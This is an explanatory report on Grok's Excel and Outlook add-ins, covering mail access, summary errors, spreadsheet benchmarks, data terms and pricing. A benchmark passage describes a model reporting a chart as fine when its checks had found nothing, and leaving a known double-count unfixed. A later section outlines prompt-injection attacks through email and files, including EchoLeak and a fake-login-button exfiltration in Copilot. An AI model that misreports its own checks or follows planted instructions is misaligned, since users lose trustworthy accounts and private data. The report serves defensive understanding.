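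A user can test the explanation when setting up the add-in. A Microsoft screen that asks for Mail.ReadWrite would be strong evidence for it. The user can then open one message and ask Grok for the subject of a different, recent one. If the open thread doesn't mention that other message, a correct answer means Grok can read beyond the active message.

Grok may give the right answer without showing a permission screen because an administrator has already approved access for the whole organisation, or because the user connected Outlook to Grok months earlier. Checking the list of approved applications in the Microsoft account would help to show whether access had already been granted.

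### A summary with the wrong deadline

How much mail Grok can reach affects even a simple summary. In this invented thread, Priya is organising a brochure and returns to her inbox on Wednesday afternoon.

| Message | Sent | From | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Monday, September 7 | Priya | The text is due on Friday, September 18. Lena will write it and Tom will book the printer. |
| 2 | Tuesday, 11:30 | Tom | I've booked the printer, but they need everything earlier. The text is now due on Wednesday, September 16. |
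| 3 | Tuesday, 14:05 | Lena | Wednesday is fine. Priya, I still need the photo credits. |
| 4 | Wednesday, 10:20 | Maya, replying to message 1 | I'll start the layout when the text arrives on the 18th. What paper size do you want? |

Priya opens Maya's message and asks Grok what has happened. A correct summary would be:

*The text is now due on Wednesday, September 16, two days earlier than planned, because of the printer. Lena is writing it, and Tom has booked the printer. You still owe Lena the photo credits. Maya needs a paper size and doesn't seem to know about the new date.*

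A faulty one might be:

*The text is due on Friday, September 18. Lena is writing it, and Tom will book the printer. Maya is waiting for you to choose a paper size.*

The faulty summary is easy to believe because it names the right people and its deadline matches the newest message in the thread. If Priya looks for the source of the date, she'll find September 18 in message 1 and "the 18th" in message 4. This won't reveal the error, because the date was correct on Monday.

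Grok could make this mistake by reading all four messages and giving too much weight to the newest one, or by not having access to Tom's message. Maya answered message 1, so her email program would normally quote only that message below her reply. If Grok can read only the message Priya has open, it gets Maya's reply and Priya's original plan, but nothing from Tom or Lena. Anthropic lists reading a whole thread among the features that need separate approval in Claude's add-in.

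To tell the two summaries apart, Priya has to check whether the deadline changed later. She can ask Grok to list every message in the thread, with its sender, time and any dates it contains, then compare the list with the thread in Outlook. If Tom's and Lena's messages are missing from the list, Grok probably didn't have access to them. If all four messages are there but the summary gives September 18, Grok misread the thread.

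She can also do this without Grok by searching the Outlook thread for "due", which brings up Tom's message. Lena accepted his change and nobody reversed it. Maya's later message doesn't restore the old date, because she was replying to the original plan.

For important threads, Anthropic advises users to check Claude's summaries against the emails it cites. SpaceXAI doesn't mention citations for Grok in Outlook. In this thread, citations would help only if Priya also read the messages the summary left out.

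If Priya skips the check and asks Grok to answer Maya, the draft will probably give a paper size and confirm September 18 in Priya's usual style. Grok won't send the draft itself, but Priya will have no reason to hold it back.

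## How reliable is Grok's work on spreadsheets and email?

Grok can probably handle a single formula or a short cleaning job well, but it is likely to make mistakes in large workbooks with many linked sheets. This estimate is based on tests of similar models and products, because SpaceXAI gave no spreadsheet score in its launch posts for Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.7. For email, the best evidence comes from trials of Microsoft's assistant, which measured time savings better than mistakes.

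### Which model runs the add-ins

In July, Grok 4.5 was the default model in the Excel, Word and PowerPoint add-ins, according to SpaceXAI's developer documentation page *grok-4.5*. SpaceXAI didn't mention Outlook there, so it is less certain which model its add-in used.

A bad result from Grok in Excel in June is weak evidence about the add-in a month later, because the user almost certainly had an older model. Grok 4.5 came out on July 8. SpaceXAI wrote in *Introducing Grok 4.5* (2026) that the model wasn't yet available in any of its products in the European Union and that it expected to offer it there in mid-July.

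SpaceXAI has since released Grok 4.6, in August, and Grok 4.7, on September 21. The list of where the newest model runs, on SpaceXAI's developer page *Grok 4.7*, was last updated on October 10 and no longer includes the Office add-ins. SpaceXAI may have left the add-ins on an older model or just removed them from the list, so the list doesn't show which model Excel users get today. Asking Grok in the side panel isn't a reliable way to find out either, because language models often get their own version wrong.

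| | Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Launch | July 8, 2026 | September 21, 2026 |
| Input | Text and images | Text and images |
| Context window for developers | 500,000 tokens | 500,000 tokens |
| Reasoning settings | Low, medium, high | Low, medium, high, extra high |
| Developer price per million tokens | $2 in, $6 out | $2 in, $6 out |

A context window is the maximum amount of text a model can take in at once, measured in tokens (short pieces of text). The 500,000-token figure for the older model comes from SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5*, which describes the version that developers use. Cursor's *Grok 4.5* gives only 256,000 tokens for the same model inside Cursor, a coding program whose maker helped train the model. The limit in SpaceXAI's Excel add-in could be either figure or a different one.

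This matters in big workbooks. If each cell takes five tokens on average, a 500,000-token window holds about 100,000 cells and a 256,000-token window holds about 51,000, before counting the user's instructions and Grok's own work.

### What SpaceXAI's own scores measure

SpaceXAI's post about Grok 4.5 backed its claims about office work with one result, first place on a legal benchmark from Harvey, a company that makes AI tools for lawyers. The other scores in the post were for coding. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026) gives more results for the newer model and compares it with rivals including Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and two OpenAI models.

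| Test | Type of work | Grok 4.7 | Grok 4.6 | Rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Professional tasks | 1,695 | 1,605 | Fable 5.1: 1,735; GPT-6 Astra: 1,542 |
| AA Briefcase v1.1 | Office work lasting several hours | 1,657 | 1,546 | Fable 5.1: 1,678; GPT-5.6 Sol: 1,487 |
| Harvey Legal Agent Benchmark | Legal work | 19.6% | 15.8% | Fable 5.1: 6.7%; GPT-5.6 Sol: 2.5% |

GDPval tests models on tasks from professions such as law, nursing and financial analysis, and their work can include spreadsheets as well as documents and diagrams. The first two rows give Elo ratings, which come from chess. In the version run by the testing company Artificial Analysis, two models get the same task and a third picks the better result. On the usual Elo scale, a 40-point lead means winning about 56% of comparisons, so Grok 4.7 would lose to Fable 5.1 slightly more often than it won. It would beat GPT-6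 Astra about 71% of the time.

A rating like this ranks models but doesn't measure how often their work is correct. If two models each build a budget that leaves out December, one of them is still rated higher.

Ratings from different months aren't reliably comparable either. In August, Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6 returns SpaceXAI to the intelligence frontier* (2026) gave Grok 4.6 a rating of 1,753 on its version of GDPval, behind only Claude Opus 5. SpaceXAI's September chart gives the same model 1,605. Comparing the August figure with Grok 4.7's 1,695 would make the newer model look worse. The difference between Grok 4.6's two ratings is probably due to a change in the test, which Artificial Analysis called version 2 in August and now lists as version 2.1 in *Intelligence Benchmarking*, its description of its methods.

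The praise for Grok's Excel skills rests on less evidence. TechRadar wrote that Grok 4.5 "is said to be an Excel genius", but the article's only support is SpaceXAI's statement about Grok Build, its coding agent. The company gave no score with that statement, so readers can't tell from it how often the model gets the numbers right. The statement is still somewhat relevant to the add-in, which used the same model in July.

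### How a spreadsheet benchmark marks the work

A test with a known right answer is a better guide. *SpreadsheetBench 2* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has 321 tasks in which a model must complete a workbook, repair one or make a chart. Financial experts built correct workbooks, mostly from real company data, then removed parts or added errors. Two other experts solved each task independently to check that it had one clear answer. The average workbook has about 12 sheets, and the average task requires changes to almost 600 cells.

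In one task, the model has to finish a nine-sheet financial model of Procter & Gamble. Part of the job is to calculate the ratio of debt to equity, the owners' stake in the company. Claude Opus 4.6 looked at a nearby formula for a different ratio, which adds long-term and short-term borrowing, and copied that sum:

- Claude's formula: =(F95+F90)/F103
- Correct formula, according to the experts: =F90/F103

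The experts counted only long-term borrowing. In one cell, Claude's ratio was 0.4591 and theirs was 0.2265, so Claude's made the company seem to have about twice as much debt for its size. Excel shows no error in such a case, just as it showed none for the wrong exponent in the budget example.

Claude got 88% of the required cells right but failed this task, because a single wrong cell fails it. That strict rule is a little harsh here, since many analysts include short-term borrowing in this ratio and a human newcomer might have made the same choice. But anyone working with a particular company's model has to follow the definitions already in it.

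The researchers report both the share of required cells that are right and the share of tasks with no mistakes at all. The results for Claude Opus 4.6, the best of the eight models, were far apart:

| Type of task | Average cells to change | Required cells right | Tasks fully right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filling in a template | 66 | 92% | 53% |
| Financial modelling | 1,165 | 90% | 34% |
| Finding and fixing errors | 657 | 50% | 12% |

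Long tasks leave very little room for error. If a model got each cell right 99.9% of the time, and its mistakes were independent, it would complete a task of 1,165 cells without a mistake only about 31% of the time. Real mistakes tend to come in groups, since one bad formula can spoil a whole row, but even a small error rate still adds up over a long task.

Across all tasks, including charts, Claude completed 35% correctly, and GPT-5.2 came second with 27%. None of the eight models tested was a version of Grok. The scores date from March, so newer models may well do better.

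The individual failures are more useful to someone supervising Grok. Claude found three cases of double counting in a model of the car-repair chain Monro, fixed two, and left the third to focus on clear errors, so one total stayed about 15% too high. When asked to correct font colours in another workbook, Claude changed a value from -0.3 to 0.3. In a third task, none of its checks on a chart produced a useful result, but it reported that the chart was fine.

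A user who asks an assistant to find errors should ask for a list of every error it found, including those it chose not to fix, rather than rely on its report that it has checked the work.

### Newer tests and easier ones

The newest models still fail most attempts at hard questions about workbooks. As of September, *GDP.xlsx* (Garre, Mehta and Chen, 2026) had tested 20 model configurations (a model plus its reasoning setting) on 70 requests from professionals. Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best, with 38.3% of attempts fully correct, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 at 30.3% and Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 29.1%. No other configuration exceeded 25%.

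One request concerns a data dictionary, a file that explains the fields on a set of medical forms. The user wants the codes for patients who haven't left home in over four weeks and/or have arthritis. A good answer lists all eight codes for being housebound and both for arthritis, with their values, and includes nothing irrelevant. It must also state that one form has no arthritis field. An AI judge with access to the file checks seven such requirements, and an answer passes only if it meets them all.

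These scores are lower than the models would get in an ordinary office week, because each professional started from a kind of work in which AI had already failed them. The scores are better evidence of what goes wrong than of how well the models handle ordinary office work. On a question about rents, one model missed three tenancies that were listed only on another tab, one of them hidden by a filter. Of the 70 requests, 41 require connecting information from different sheets.

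Building a workbook from scratch is harder still. *MBABench-2.0* (Poeltl, Yen and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 101 financial models to build, and the best agent passed 16%. To pass, an agent had to answer every question about the numbers correctly and meet most of a long list of standards, such as keeping fixed numbers out of formulas. Most of the wrong numbers came from misread instructions or poor professional judgment. For example, one agent was supposed to model salaries paid every two weeks but entered a full month's salary for each payment.

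The finished workbooks could also be hard to audit, change or reuse. Poeltl and colleagues often found deeply nested formulas, and some timelines were fixed to one period.

*SpreadsheetBench*, by Ma, Zhang and colleagues, tests shorter tasks. Its first version has 912 questions from online Excel forums, such as how to extract part of a text from each cell in a column. Google reported that Gemini in Sheets, its spreadsheet assistant, got 70.48% of them right. *An agent with a spreadsheet engine beats one without* (Sigurðarson, 2026) reports that an agent from the software company GRID, using a Claude Sonnet model, scored 91.25% on a checked set of 400 questions. The two scores can't be compared fairly, because each company reported on its own product and the question sets differ. Still, the requests in SpaceXAI's Excel announcement, such as averages, sorts and fills, are much more like these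 questions than like a 12-sheet financial model.

### Why the add-in may differ from its model

A benchmark score depends on both the model and the tools it had during the test. Zhu and colleagues measured the effect of those tools by running one model, GLM-5, on 50 tasks with four different sets of software. It completed 15.5% of the tasks with the researchers' own software and 8.7% with two of the general coding tools.

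SpaceXAI's own figures for Grok 4.5 also suggest that a model may not keep its ranking when it moves to another product. On the coding test DeepSWE, Grok scored 62% and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 scored 56% when each ran in its own company's software. In a later version of the test, an outside company ran both models in the same software, and Grok scored 53% and Opus 59%. The change of test version may explain some of this reversal.

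Working inside Excel gives Grok one clear advantage, because Excel recalculates every formula after an edit. Grok can then check the result and correct it, if SpaceXAI has designed the add-in to do so. Sigurðarson of GRID, which sells a spreadsheet engine, argues that access to a working engine helps an agent most.

Zhu and colleagues had people run 30 of the harder tasks through Claude for Excel, ChatGPT for Excel and two similar assistants. Claude for Excel scored highest, at 15.4%. Despite having access to Excel, none of the four beat the models that ran in the researchers' own software. Thirty tasks is a small sample, so the true figure could easily be ten points higher or lower. This is still the closest thing here to a test of Grok's add-in, because these products do the same job in the same kind of side panel.

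The add-in could also do worse than its model because it has less information. In the tests above, the model could open the whole file and spend many steps exploring it. If Grok reads only the selected ranges, a user who selects the main table of rents would hide the other tab from it, and even a perfect model would miss the same three tenancies. Similarly, Grok can use comments, cell colours and hidden rows only if the add-in passes them on.

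Hands-on reviews could answer some of these questions, but TechRadar described the add-in's features without reporting a test. Even a careful reviewer would need more than a few examples. An assistant that fails one task in four would still get a perfect score on a 10-task test about once in 18 tries. An assistant that fails one task in ten would get a perfect score on a 30-task test about once in 24 tries.

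A company considering paying for Grok can run a more useful test with its own old workbooks, because it already knows the right answers and the files contain its own odd layouts and definitions. The test should include some tasks with a known error and some questions the file can't answer, because a confident answer to an impossible question is among the most harmful results.

### Time saved in real offices

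The strongest evidence on email comes from a randomised trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot, Microsoft's assistant for its Office programs. In *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned access to the assistant among 7,137 workers at 66 firms. In the second half of the six-month trial, workers who used it spent about two hours less on email each week. The researchers did not find a change in the amount or mix of work. Some of them work for Microsoft, but the random assignment and large sample make the result fairly convincing.

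Saving two hours a week on email is a lot, and Grok offers the same basic help as Copilot with long threads and replies. But the trial measured time rather than accuracy, so the savings could include time saved by people who trusted a summary with the wrong deadline. Copilot could also draw on the user's wider mailbox. If Grok can read only the open message, its users should expect to save less time.

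Britain's Department for Business and Trade gave Copilot to about 1,000 staff in a trial in late 2024, and its evaluation, published in 2025, also covered quality. In a smaller exercise with set tasks, people with Copilot wrote better emails than people without it, and wrote them very slightly faster. But they analysed data in Excel more slowly and less accurately.

Staff who kept diaries during the same trial had reported that Copilot saved them time on data analysis. Both findings could be true of different tasks, but staff may also have remembered how quickly an answer appeared and forgotten the time they spent correcting it. Any timing of Grok should include the time spent checking its work.

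The Excel result is the most dated part of this evidence, because the models of late 2024 were much weaker than Grok 4.5. A repeat of the exercise today might well favour the assistant. The work of better models still needs review, though. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for its employees.

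## Where do workbook and mail data go, and what can go wrong?

Grok almost certainly has to send cell contents to SpaceXAI's servers to answer questions about them, although the company promises Excel users that "Data never leaves the workbook". What the company may do with that data afterwards depends on whether the user signed in with a personal or business account. A separate danger is that Grok might follow instructions that other people have written in an email or shared file.

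### What has to leave the workbook

SpaceXAI presents the promise as a selling point in the part of its product page about running scenarios. On Marketplace, SpaceXAI says the add-in can read and change the document and send data over the internet.

How much data has to leave the workbook depends on the request. In the small company's budget, growth is in B2, fixed costs are in B4 and profit is in B5. To rerun the forecast with new assumptions, Grok needs the labels in column A, which show what each cell holds. It could then enter the new growth and fixed-cost figures without receiving the old ones, and Excel would recalculate profit. To explain why profit fell, Grok needs the figures, and to check whether the calculation is right, it needs the formula too.

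Taken literally, the promise is almost certainly false, because even the first request sends the labels and the owner's instruction to the model. Only a model running on the owner's computer could avoid this, and SpaceXAI hasn't described one for the add-in.

The claim could be true in a narrower sense, that the workbook file can stay where the owner saved it. SpaceXAI probably meant this, since it advertises "no exports, no copied tables" at the top of the same page. The results of a scenario also stay in the sheet. But neither helps an accountant who has agreed to keep a client's figures off other companies' servers.

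SpaceXAI doesn't promise on the page to delete the cell contents as soon as Grok has answered, although that is a third possible reading. Its standard terms allow it to keep content for longer.

The promise that Grok reads only the ranges the user picks is easier to reconcile with the Marketplace listing. The permission listed there covers what the add-in could read, and SpaceXAI can program it to read less. Users still have to trust that the company's code keeps to the ranges they pick.

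Even if SpaceXAI keeps that promise, other data can leave. Grok can search the web, and a search for news about a late-paying customer would probably include the customer's name. The add-in can also use connectors to fetch recent emails and shared files, which are outside any range the user selected.

A company's IT department can check some of this by measuring how much data the add-in sends. If someone selects ten cells in a 40-megabyte workbook and the computer then uploads 40 megabytes, the add-in has probably sent far more than the selection. A small upload is less conclusive, because a whole sheet of numbers can take up little space.

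### The uploads from Grok Build

A researcher found a mismatch of this kind in Grok Build, SpaceXAI's coding assistant, about a week before the Excel announcement. The assistant was sending entire code repositories (all the files of a software project) to storage the company controlled. In one test, it uploaded 5.1 gigabytes for a task that needed 192 kilobytes, about 26,000 times as much, according to Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026).

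The uploads appeared to stop soon after the researcher published the findings, without users installing an update. SpaceXAI said it never kept code from customers with zero-data-retention agreements, under which it promises not to store their content. Musk promised to delete everything users had uploaded until then. Axios noted that it was still unclear how long the company had stored the data, whether anyone had looked at it and how customers could verify the deletion.

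Grok Build, another SpaceXAI product, sent far more data than its task required, and it took an outsider to discover this. That isn't evidence that the Excel add-in uploads whole workbooks, because a coding assistant is more likely to need many files. But it is a good reason to measure the add-in's uploads before using it on confidential workbooks.

The uploads stopped through a change on SpaceXAI's servers. The company can change the add-ins the same way, so a clean result from such a test in July may not hold in December.

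### Personal and business accounts

SpaceXSI, formerly SpaceXAI, has separate contracts for individuals and businesses, and the current versions of both date from October 27. The consumer *Terms of Service* (2026) covers Grok and its associated applications and tools, while the enterprise *Terms of Service* (2026) covers whatever services a business orders. The company doesn't name the add-ins, Excel or Outlook in the clauses on content, training and deletion, but it defines its services broadly enough to include them.

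| | Personal account | Business account |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The user can choose whether the company trains on their content | No training, subject to the company's disclosures and the customer's settings |
| Retention | Generally until the user deletes the conversation | Up to 30 days after the session, with exceptions |
| Deletion on request | Can take up to 30 days | Typically within 30 days |
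| Company's right to use content | Permanent and for any purpose | For providing the service, preventing abuse and checking safety and compliance |
| Other people's information | The user guarantees having permission to share it | The customer may send personal data only through a zero-retention service |

Which terms cover the data depends more on the type of account than on who owns the data. If an employee opens the company budget and signs in with a personal SuperGrok subscription, the budget most likely goes to SpaceXSI under the consumer terms. One exception is an account registered with a work email address, which SpaceXSI may link to the employer's subscription. The employer's administrator can then monitor and control the account.

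Under the consumer terms, users keep ownership of their content but grant SpaceXSI an irrevocable right to copy, publish and adapt it "for any purpose". A separate clause covers users' choice about whether their content is used for training. It would be odd if the general licence overrode that choice, but the company doesn't explain how the two fit together. Deleting a conversation should remove the text from the company's systems, but it does not end the licence.

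Opting out of training also has limits. xAI's *Consumer FAQs* (2025) said that users could turn off "Improve the model" to stop the company from training on their new conversations, but that it could still train on feedback they chose to send. Users who have opted out may therefore want to avoid rating Grok's answers about a confidential sheet. xAI also said it might keep deleted conversations for safety, security or legal reasons, or after separating them from the user's account and identity.

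That guidance was for Grok's website and mobile app, and it is more than a year older than the add-ins. The setting probably applies to the side panel too, because the user signs in with a Grok account, but SpaceXSI hasn't confirmed this. X has its own terms and training setting for Grok on X, and SpaceXSI hasn't said which setting applies in Outlook to people who pay for Grok through X, so switching off both is safer for them.

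SpaceXSI also has a privacy policy, which it describes as separate from the consumer contract. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to such documents, quotes a clause from the July version in *User content used for model training* (2026). The clause let the company use content to improve its service and conduct research. The current policy is dated October 11, and ConductAtlas had not checked whether it still contained the clause.

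For businesses, the ban on training is "subject to disclosures to Customer and Customer-controlled user settings", so an administrator should check those settings before telling staff that Grok is never trained on their files. The 30-day limit has exceptions, including for legal duties, safety and suspected abuse. SpaceXSI may also create anonymised data from a customer's use of the service and keep it for any lawful purpose.

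### Why ordinary mail is a problem for business customers

Business customers can also use a zero-data-retention version of SpaceXSI's developer interface. The company promises to delete their content when it delivers the response or an hour after processing, whichever comes first. It keeps no logs or backups of that content, even for legal purposes.

SpaceXSI's *Data Processing Addendum* (2026), which took effect on September 22, requires business customers to send personal data only through the zero-retention interface. Sending it any other way is a material breach of the contract, and SpaceXSI takes no responsibility for what happens to the data.

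Under European law, personal data includes any information about an identifiable person. A sender's name and address count, so nearly every work email contains personal data, as do payroll sheets, customer lists and many budgets.

SpaceXSI hasn't said whether the add-ins use the zero-retention interface. If they do, the company should delete a summarised thread within about an hour, and the 30-day limit doesn't matter. If they don't, a business customer could break its contract by asking Grok to summarise an ordinary email. It seems strange to sell an email assistant on those terms, so the company may have made or intend an exception, but a customer can't rely on one that isn't in writing.

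The addendum doesn't settle the matter. In it, SpaceXSI describes how it encrypts and backs up stored content, and promises to report a security breach involving personal data within 48 hours where feasible. It also expects requests to contain some personal data "incidentally". These provisions would have little purpose if all personal data went through a service that stores nothing. Before using Grok on staff mailboxes, a business should ask SpaceXSI in writing which interface the Outlook add-in uses.

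American customers must sign a separate agreement before they send health data protected by US law, and they must also use the zero-retention interface for that data.

### Connectors and other people's messages

SpaceXAI made a stronger promise about its Outlook connector than about the add-in. On the connector's help page, SpaceXAI said it did not train on users' email or calendar data and that "Nothing is stored" on its servers. The page predates the Outlook add-in, which may not use the connector, so the promise may not cover messages opened beside the side panel.

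It is also hard to see how the promise works in practice. Suppose Priya, who is organising the brochure, asks Grok through the connector when the text is due. Grok finds Tom's message and replies that the deadline is now September 16. If the company saves that conversation in her history, it has stored information from Tom's email, even if it hasn't stored the email itself. To keep the promise in full, the company would have to leave such conversations out of the history or remove the parts that came from email.

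A help page may not be binding for individuals, because the consumer terms exclude statements by the company's employees or representatives from the agreement. Business customers are in a somewhat better position, since their contract allows the company's documentation to set a different retention period.

Priya may have agreed to the consumer terms, but Tom and Lena haven't, and she controls the training setting that applies to their words. The terms require her to guarantee that she has all the rights and permissions needed to share what she submits and, as far as the law allows, to cover SpaceXSI's costs if her input leads to a legal claim. Few people ask every sender's permission before summarising a thread, so many users are probably giving a guarantee they can't support.

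Sharing mail with another company matters most when the user has promised to keep the contents private, as with a job applicant's medical details or a client's merger plans. Opting out of training doesn't solve this, because the other company still receives the message.

### How a stranger's text can steer Grok

Prompt injection works because a language model receives both the user's request and the material it is working on as text. The model has to infer which instructions come from the user, and it sometimes mistakenly follows instructions in the material.

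In Outlook, anyone who knows the user's address can send hostile text. Grok may read it while sweeping recent mail, even if the user never opens the message. In the kind of sweep SpaceXAI describes, the sender could try to get the message listed as needing a reply, have a warning from the bank moved to junk, or change a summary, for example by replacing a supplier's account number with their own.

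Hostile text can reach a workbook indirectly, in a customer's order file, a comments column that the public fills in through a web form, or a page that Grok finds in a search. Connectors add another route, because a request made in Excel can bring in recent emails. A stranger's message could then affect a forecast even if nobody opened Outlook.

The harm this does depends on what else Grok can reach. If it can see only a harmless email and write only a summary, the worst result is a bad summary, but if it can also read private files and contact outside websites, it could send those files' contents to someone else. Web search terms can carry information, and a few Excel functions contact a web address when they calculate.

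The user may also have to bear losses caused by Grok's actions. SpaceXSI's consumer terms make the user responsible for "Agentic Actions", which are things Grok does on the user's behalf, including sending messages and changing files. SpaceXSI disclaims liability for these actions where the law allows. Its general limit on damages is $100 or the amount the user has paid, whichever is greater, except in cases of gross negligence or wilful misconduct.

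### Two cases in Microsoft's assistant

In June 2025, the security company Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw that made such attacks possible against Microsoft 365 Copilot. An attacker only had to send an email. When the recipient later asked Copilot an ordinary question about work, Copilot could retrieve the email along with private material and follow the attacker's instructions. Its reply could send private information to an outside server without the recipient clicking on anything.

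Microsoft rated the flaw critical and fixed it on its own servers, so customers didn't have to install an update. It said no customers had been affected. The case is important because the attack didn't require the recipient to click a link, so even someone who followed the usual advice about suspicious links could have been exposed.

Later in 2025, the security researcher Adam Logue described an attack on the same assistant that began with an Office file. When a user asked Copilot to summarise the file, hidden instructions made it look up the user's recent emails and put their contents into the link behind a fake login button. This attack worked only if the user clicked the button, but the button appeared in Copilot's own reply, where people are less likely to be suspicious. Microsoft responded by disabling links in the kind of diagram Logue had used to make the button.

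That fix closed one way for data to leave, but the model can still miss hostile instructions, and no company yet has a reliable way to make a model recognise all of them. The design around the model therefore matters a lot, including which files it can open and which websites it can contact.

No researcher appears to have published a vulnerability in Grok's Excel or Outlook add-in, but that is only mildly reassuring for products this new. The Grok Build uploads were a different problem, because the product itself sent too much data without any hostile text. The Copilot cases don't show that Grok has the same flaws, since SpaceXAI may have blocked those routes. The company hasn't described how the add-ins separate a user's instructions from the text of a message, or whether the side panel loads images and links from Grok's replies.

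### What the safeguards prevent

The best protection in Outlook is that Grok's drafts stay in the mailbox until the user sends them, even if hostile text causes Grok to address one to the wrong person. This works only if the user checks the recipients, including Cc and Bcc, and reads any earlier messages quoted below the reply. It doesn't stop Grok from moving mail or putting private details into a web search, and it doesn't cover the separate Outlook connector, which can draft and send emails from Grok's website and mobile apps.

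Undo can restore a workbook's contents if the user notices the bad edit and Excel still has the earlier version, but it can't bring back data that Grok has already sent. Undoing a strange formula that contains a web address may be too late, because Excel may have contacted the address as soon as Grok entered the formula.

Selecting a narrow range reduces what Grok receives, provided SpaceXAI keeps its promise to read only that range. This works well for a question about one column of sales. It doesn't protect against hostile text in the selected cells, and it can make answers worse by leaving out a second table that Grok needs. For a confidential workbook, moving the necessary cells to a new file is safer than selecting them in the original, because the add-in then can't read the other sheets by mistake.

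Working on a copy protects the original from bad edits, but an exact copy contains the same secrets and the same hostile text. The user should delete what Grok doesn't need from the copy and replace names with codes. For a question about overtime, a payroll sheet can list "Employee 14" with the hours and department. Codes reduce the risk but don't remove it, because colleagues in a small department could still work out who Employee 14 is. The user should also save the copy outside any shared folder that Grok can reach through a connector.

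Using fewer connectors limits how much data a successful attack can reach. According to SpaceXSI's *Connectors*, Grok can use a connected service automatically whenever a question relates to it. A user who connected Outlook in June to find one invoice may have forgotten the connection by August, when a question in Excel leads Grok to search their mail. Disconnecting a service after use prevents this but doesn't delete old conversations that contain information from it.

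Write access calls for more caution than read access. The SharePoint connector normally only reads files, but if an organisation turns on writing, Grok can upload and overwrite files on the user's behalf. A mistake or a hostile instruction could damage a document the user never opened. Most requests for context need only read access, so there is little reason to turn on writing for everyone.

Users should also keep passwords out of any workbook or email they show to Grok. Many offices have a sheet of shared logins, and a single question about it could send them all to SpaceXSI. Deleting the conversation wouldn't undo the exposure, as Axios pointed out about the Grok Build uploads, so the safest response is to change every password on the sheet.

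## What do the add-ins cost, who can install them and what are the alternatives?

Anyone can install the Grok add-ins for free, but the side panel works only for people who pay for Grok or X. In July, the cheapest individual plan that clearly covered both Excel and Outlook cost $30 a month. SpaceXSI has since merged its subscriptions, and its price list does not show which new plans include the add-ins.

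### What "free" meant in July

SpaceXAI called Grok for Excel "a free Microsoft 365 add-in" in its July 20 post and didn't mention a subscription, but on Marketplace it limited the add-in to its SuperGrok, Heavy, Business and Enterprise plans. The Outlook add-in was available to anyone with a paid X or SuperGrok plan, so some X subscribers could use Grok in Outlook but not in Excel.

| Plan before October 12 | Price per month | Grok in Excel | Grok in Outlook |
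|---|---|---|---|
| X Basic | $3 | No | Yes |
| X Premium | $8 | No | Yes |
| X Premium+ | $40 | No | Yes |
| SuperGrok Lite | $10 | Unclear | Yes |
| SuperGrok | $30 | Yes | Yes |
| SuperGrok Plus | $100 | Probably | Yes |
| SuperGrok Heavy | $300 | Yes | Yes |
| Grok Business | $30 per seat | Yes | Probably |

The SuperGrok prices come from *Grok Pricing 2026* (Leviim, 2026), which took them from the company's own pages. Leviim sells a browser extension for Grok users. Business Today (2026) reported the same prices for SuperGrok Lite and SuperGrok in March. The price of a business seat comes from *ICYMI*, TestingCatalog's report on the launch of that plan.

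The X prices come from Neowin's February 2025 article *X almost doubles its Premium+ pricing following Grok 3 launch*, so X may have changed some of them by July 2026. Premium+ probably still cost about $40, because in October the company put the combined price of SuperGrok, Cursor Pro (a coding subscription) and Premium+ at $90. Subtracting $30 for SuperGrok and $40 for Premium+ leaves a plausible $20 for Cursor Pro.

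Premium+ subscribers paid $10 a month more than SuperGrok subscribers but, according to the Excel listing, couldn't use Grok in a workbook.

It is unclear whether SuperGrok Lite subscribers can use the Excel add-in, because the listing names only "SuperGrok", which could mean the $30 plan or every plan with that word in its name. The Outlook listing omits Business and Enterprise. Excluding those customers would be strange, since they are the most likely to use Outlook at work, but a company should confirm that its plan includes the add-in before buying seats.

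### What the plans cost now

On October 12, SpaceXSI replaced the separate plans with a single membership called The X Subscription, which combines Grok, Cursor and X's premium features, according to Engadget's *X bundles Premium, Grok and Cursor under a single monthly subscription* (2026). The current prices are on xAI's *Pricing*, part of a website that still uses the company's old name:

| Plan | Price per month | Usage compared with Plus |
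|---|---|---|
| Plus | $8 | 1x |
| Premium | $30 | 4x |
| Super | $100 | 15x |
| Ultra | $200 | 50x |

These prices exclude tax. An annual subscription costs the same as ten monthly payments, so a year of Premium is $300 instead of $360, according to Leviim. Teams pay the individual price for each Premium, Super or Ultra seat and can't buy Plus. Enterprise customers negotiate their own price.

SpaceXSI doesn't mention the Office add-ins in this price list, so the best guide is the old plan that each new plan replaces. The company says Premium includes the benefits of SuperGrok, which suggests that it covers both Excel and Outlook. It is less clear what Plus covers. Plus is a paid X plan, so it should cover Outlook if the July rule still applies. But it may not cover Excel, because it costs the same as the old X Premium, which didn't.

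Someone who wants Grok only for Excel probably still pays $30. The merger helps people who also want the full X benefits, because Premium now includes both SuperGrok and Premium+, which together used to cost about $70 a month.

Existing subscribers can keep their old plans or switch and get a refund for unused time, according to Free Press Journal's *X Launches Unified Subscription Bundling Grok, Cursor and Premium*. Leviim points out that switching is permanent and that the company's support staff can't reverse it. A SuperGrok subscriber who relies on the Excel add-in should therefore get written confirmation before switching that the new plan includes it. A new customer can pay for one month and test both add-ins before committing to a year.

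### How far a subscription goes

SpaceXAI warned on both listings that usage limits apply, but gave no numbers. In June, the company replaced its daily limits for each product with one weekly allowance that subscribers could use on any Grok product, according to xAI's *FAQ*. Since October, the allowance has covered Cursor too.

The add-ins probably draw on the same weekly allowance as other Grok products. In its general guide to Grok, xAI tells subscribers that one allowance covers every product, but the company's lists of what counts towards it include chat, images, voice and coding, not Excel or Outlook. The add-ins may count as chat or have their own limit.

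A subscriber can check in a few minutes whether the Excel add-in uses the same allowance as other Grok products. The Usage page in Grok's settings shows the percentage already spent. If that percentage rises after a large request in Excel, with no other Grok product running, the add-in shares the allowance.

A shared allowance would matter most to people who use Grok for more than office work. A long coding job or a few videos use far more of it than a chat message, so someone who makes videos on Sunday might run short while doing the accounts on Friday.

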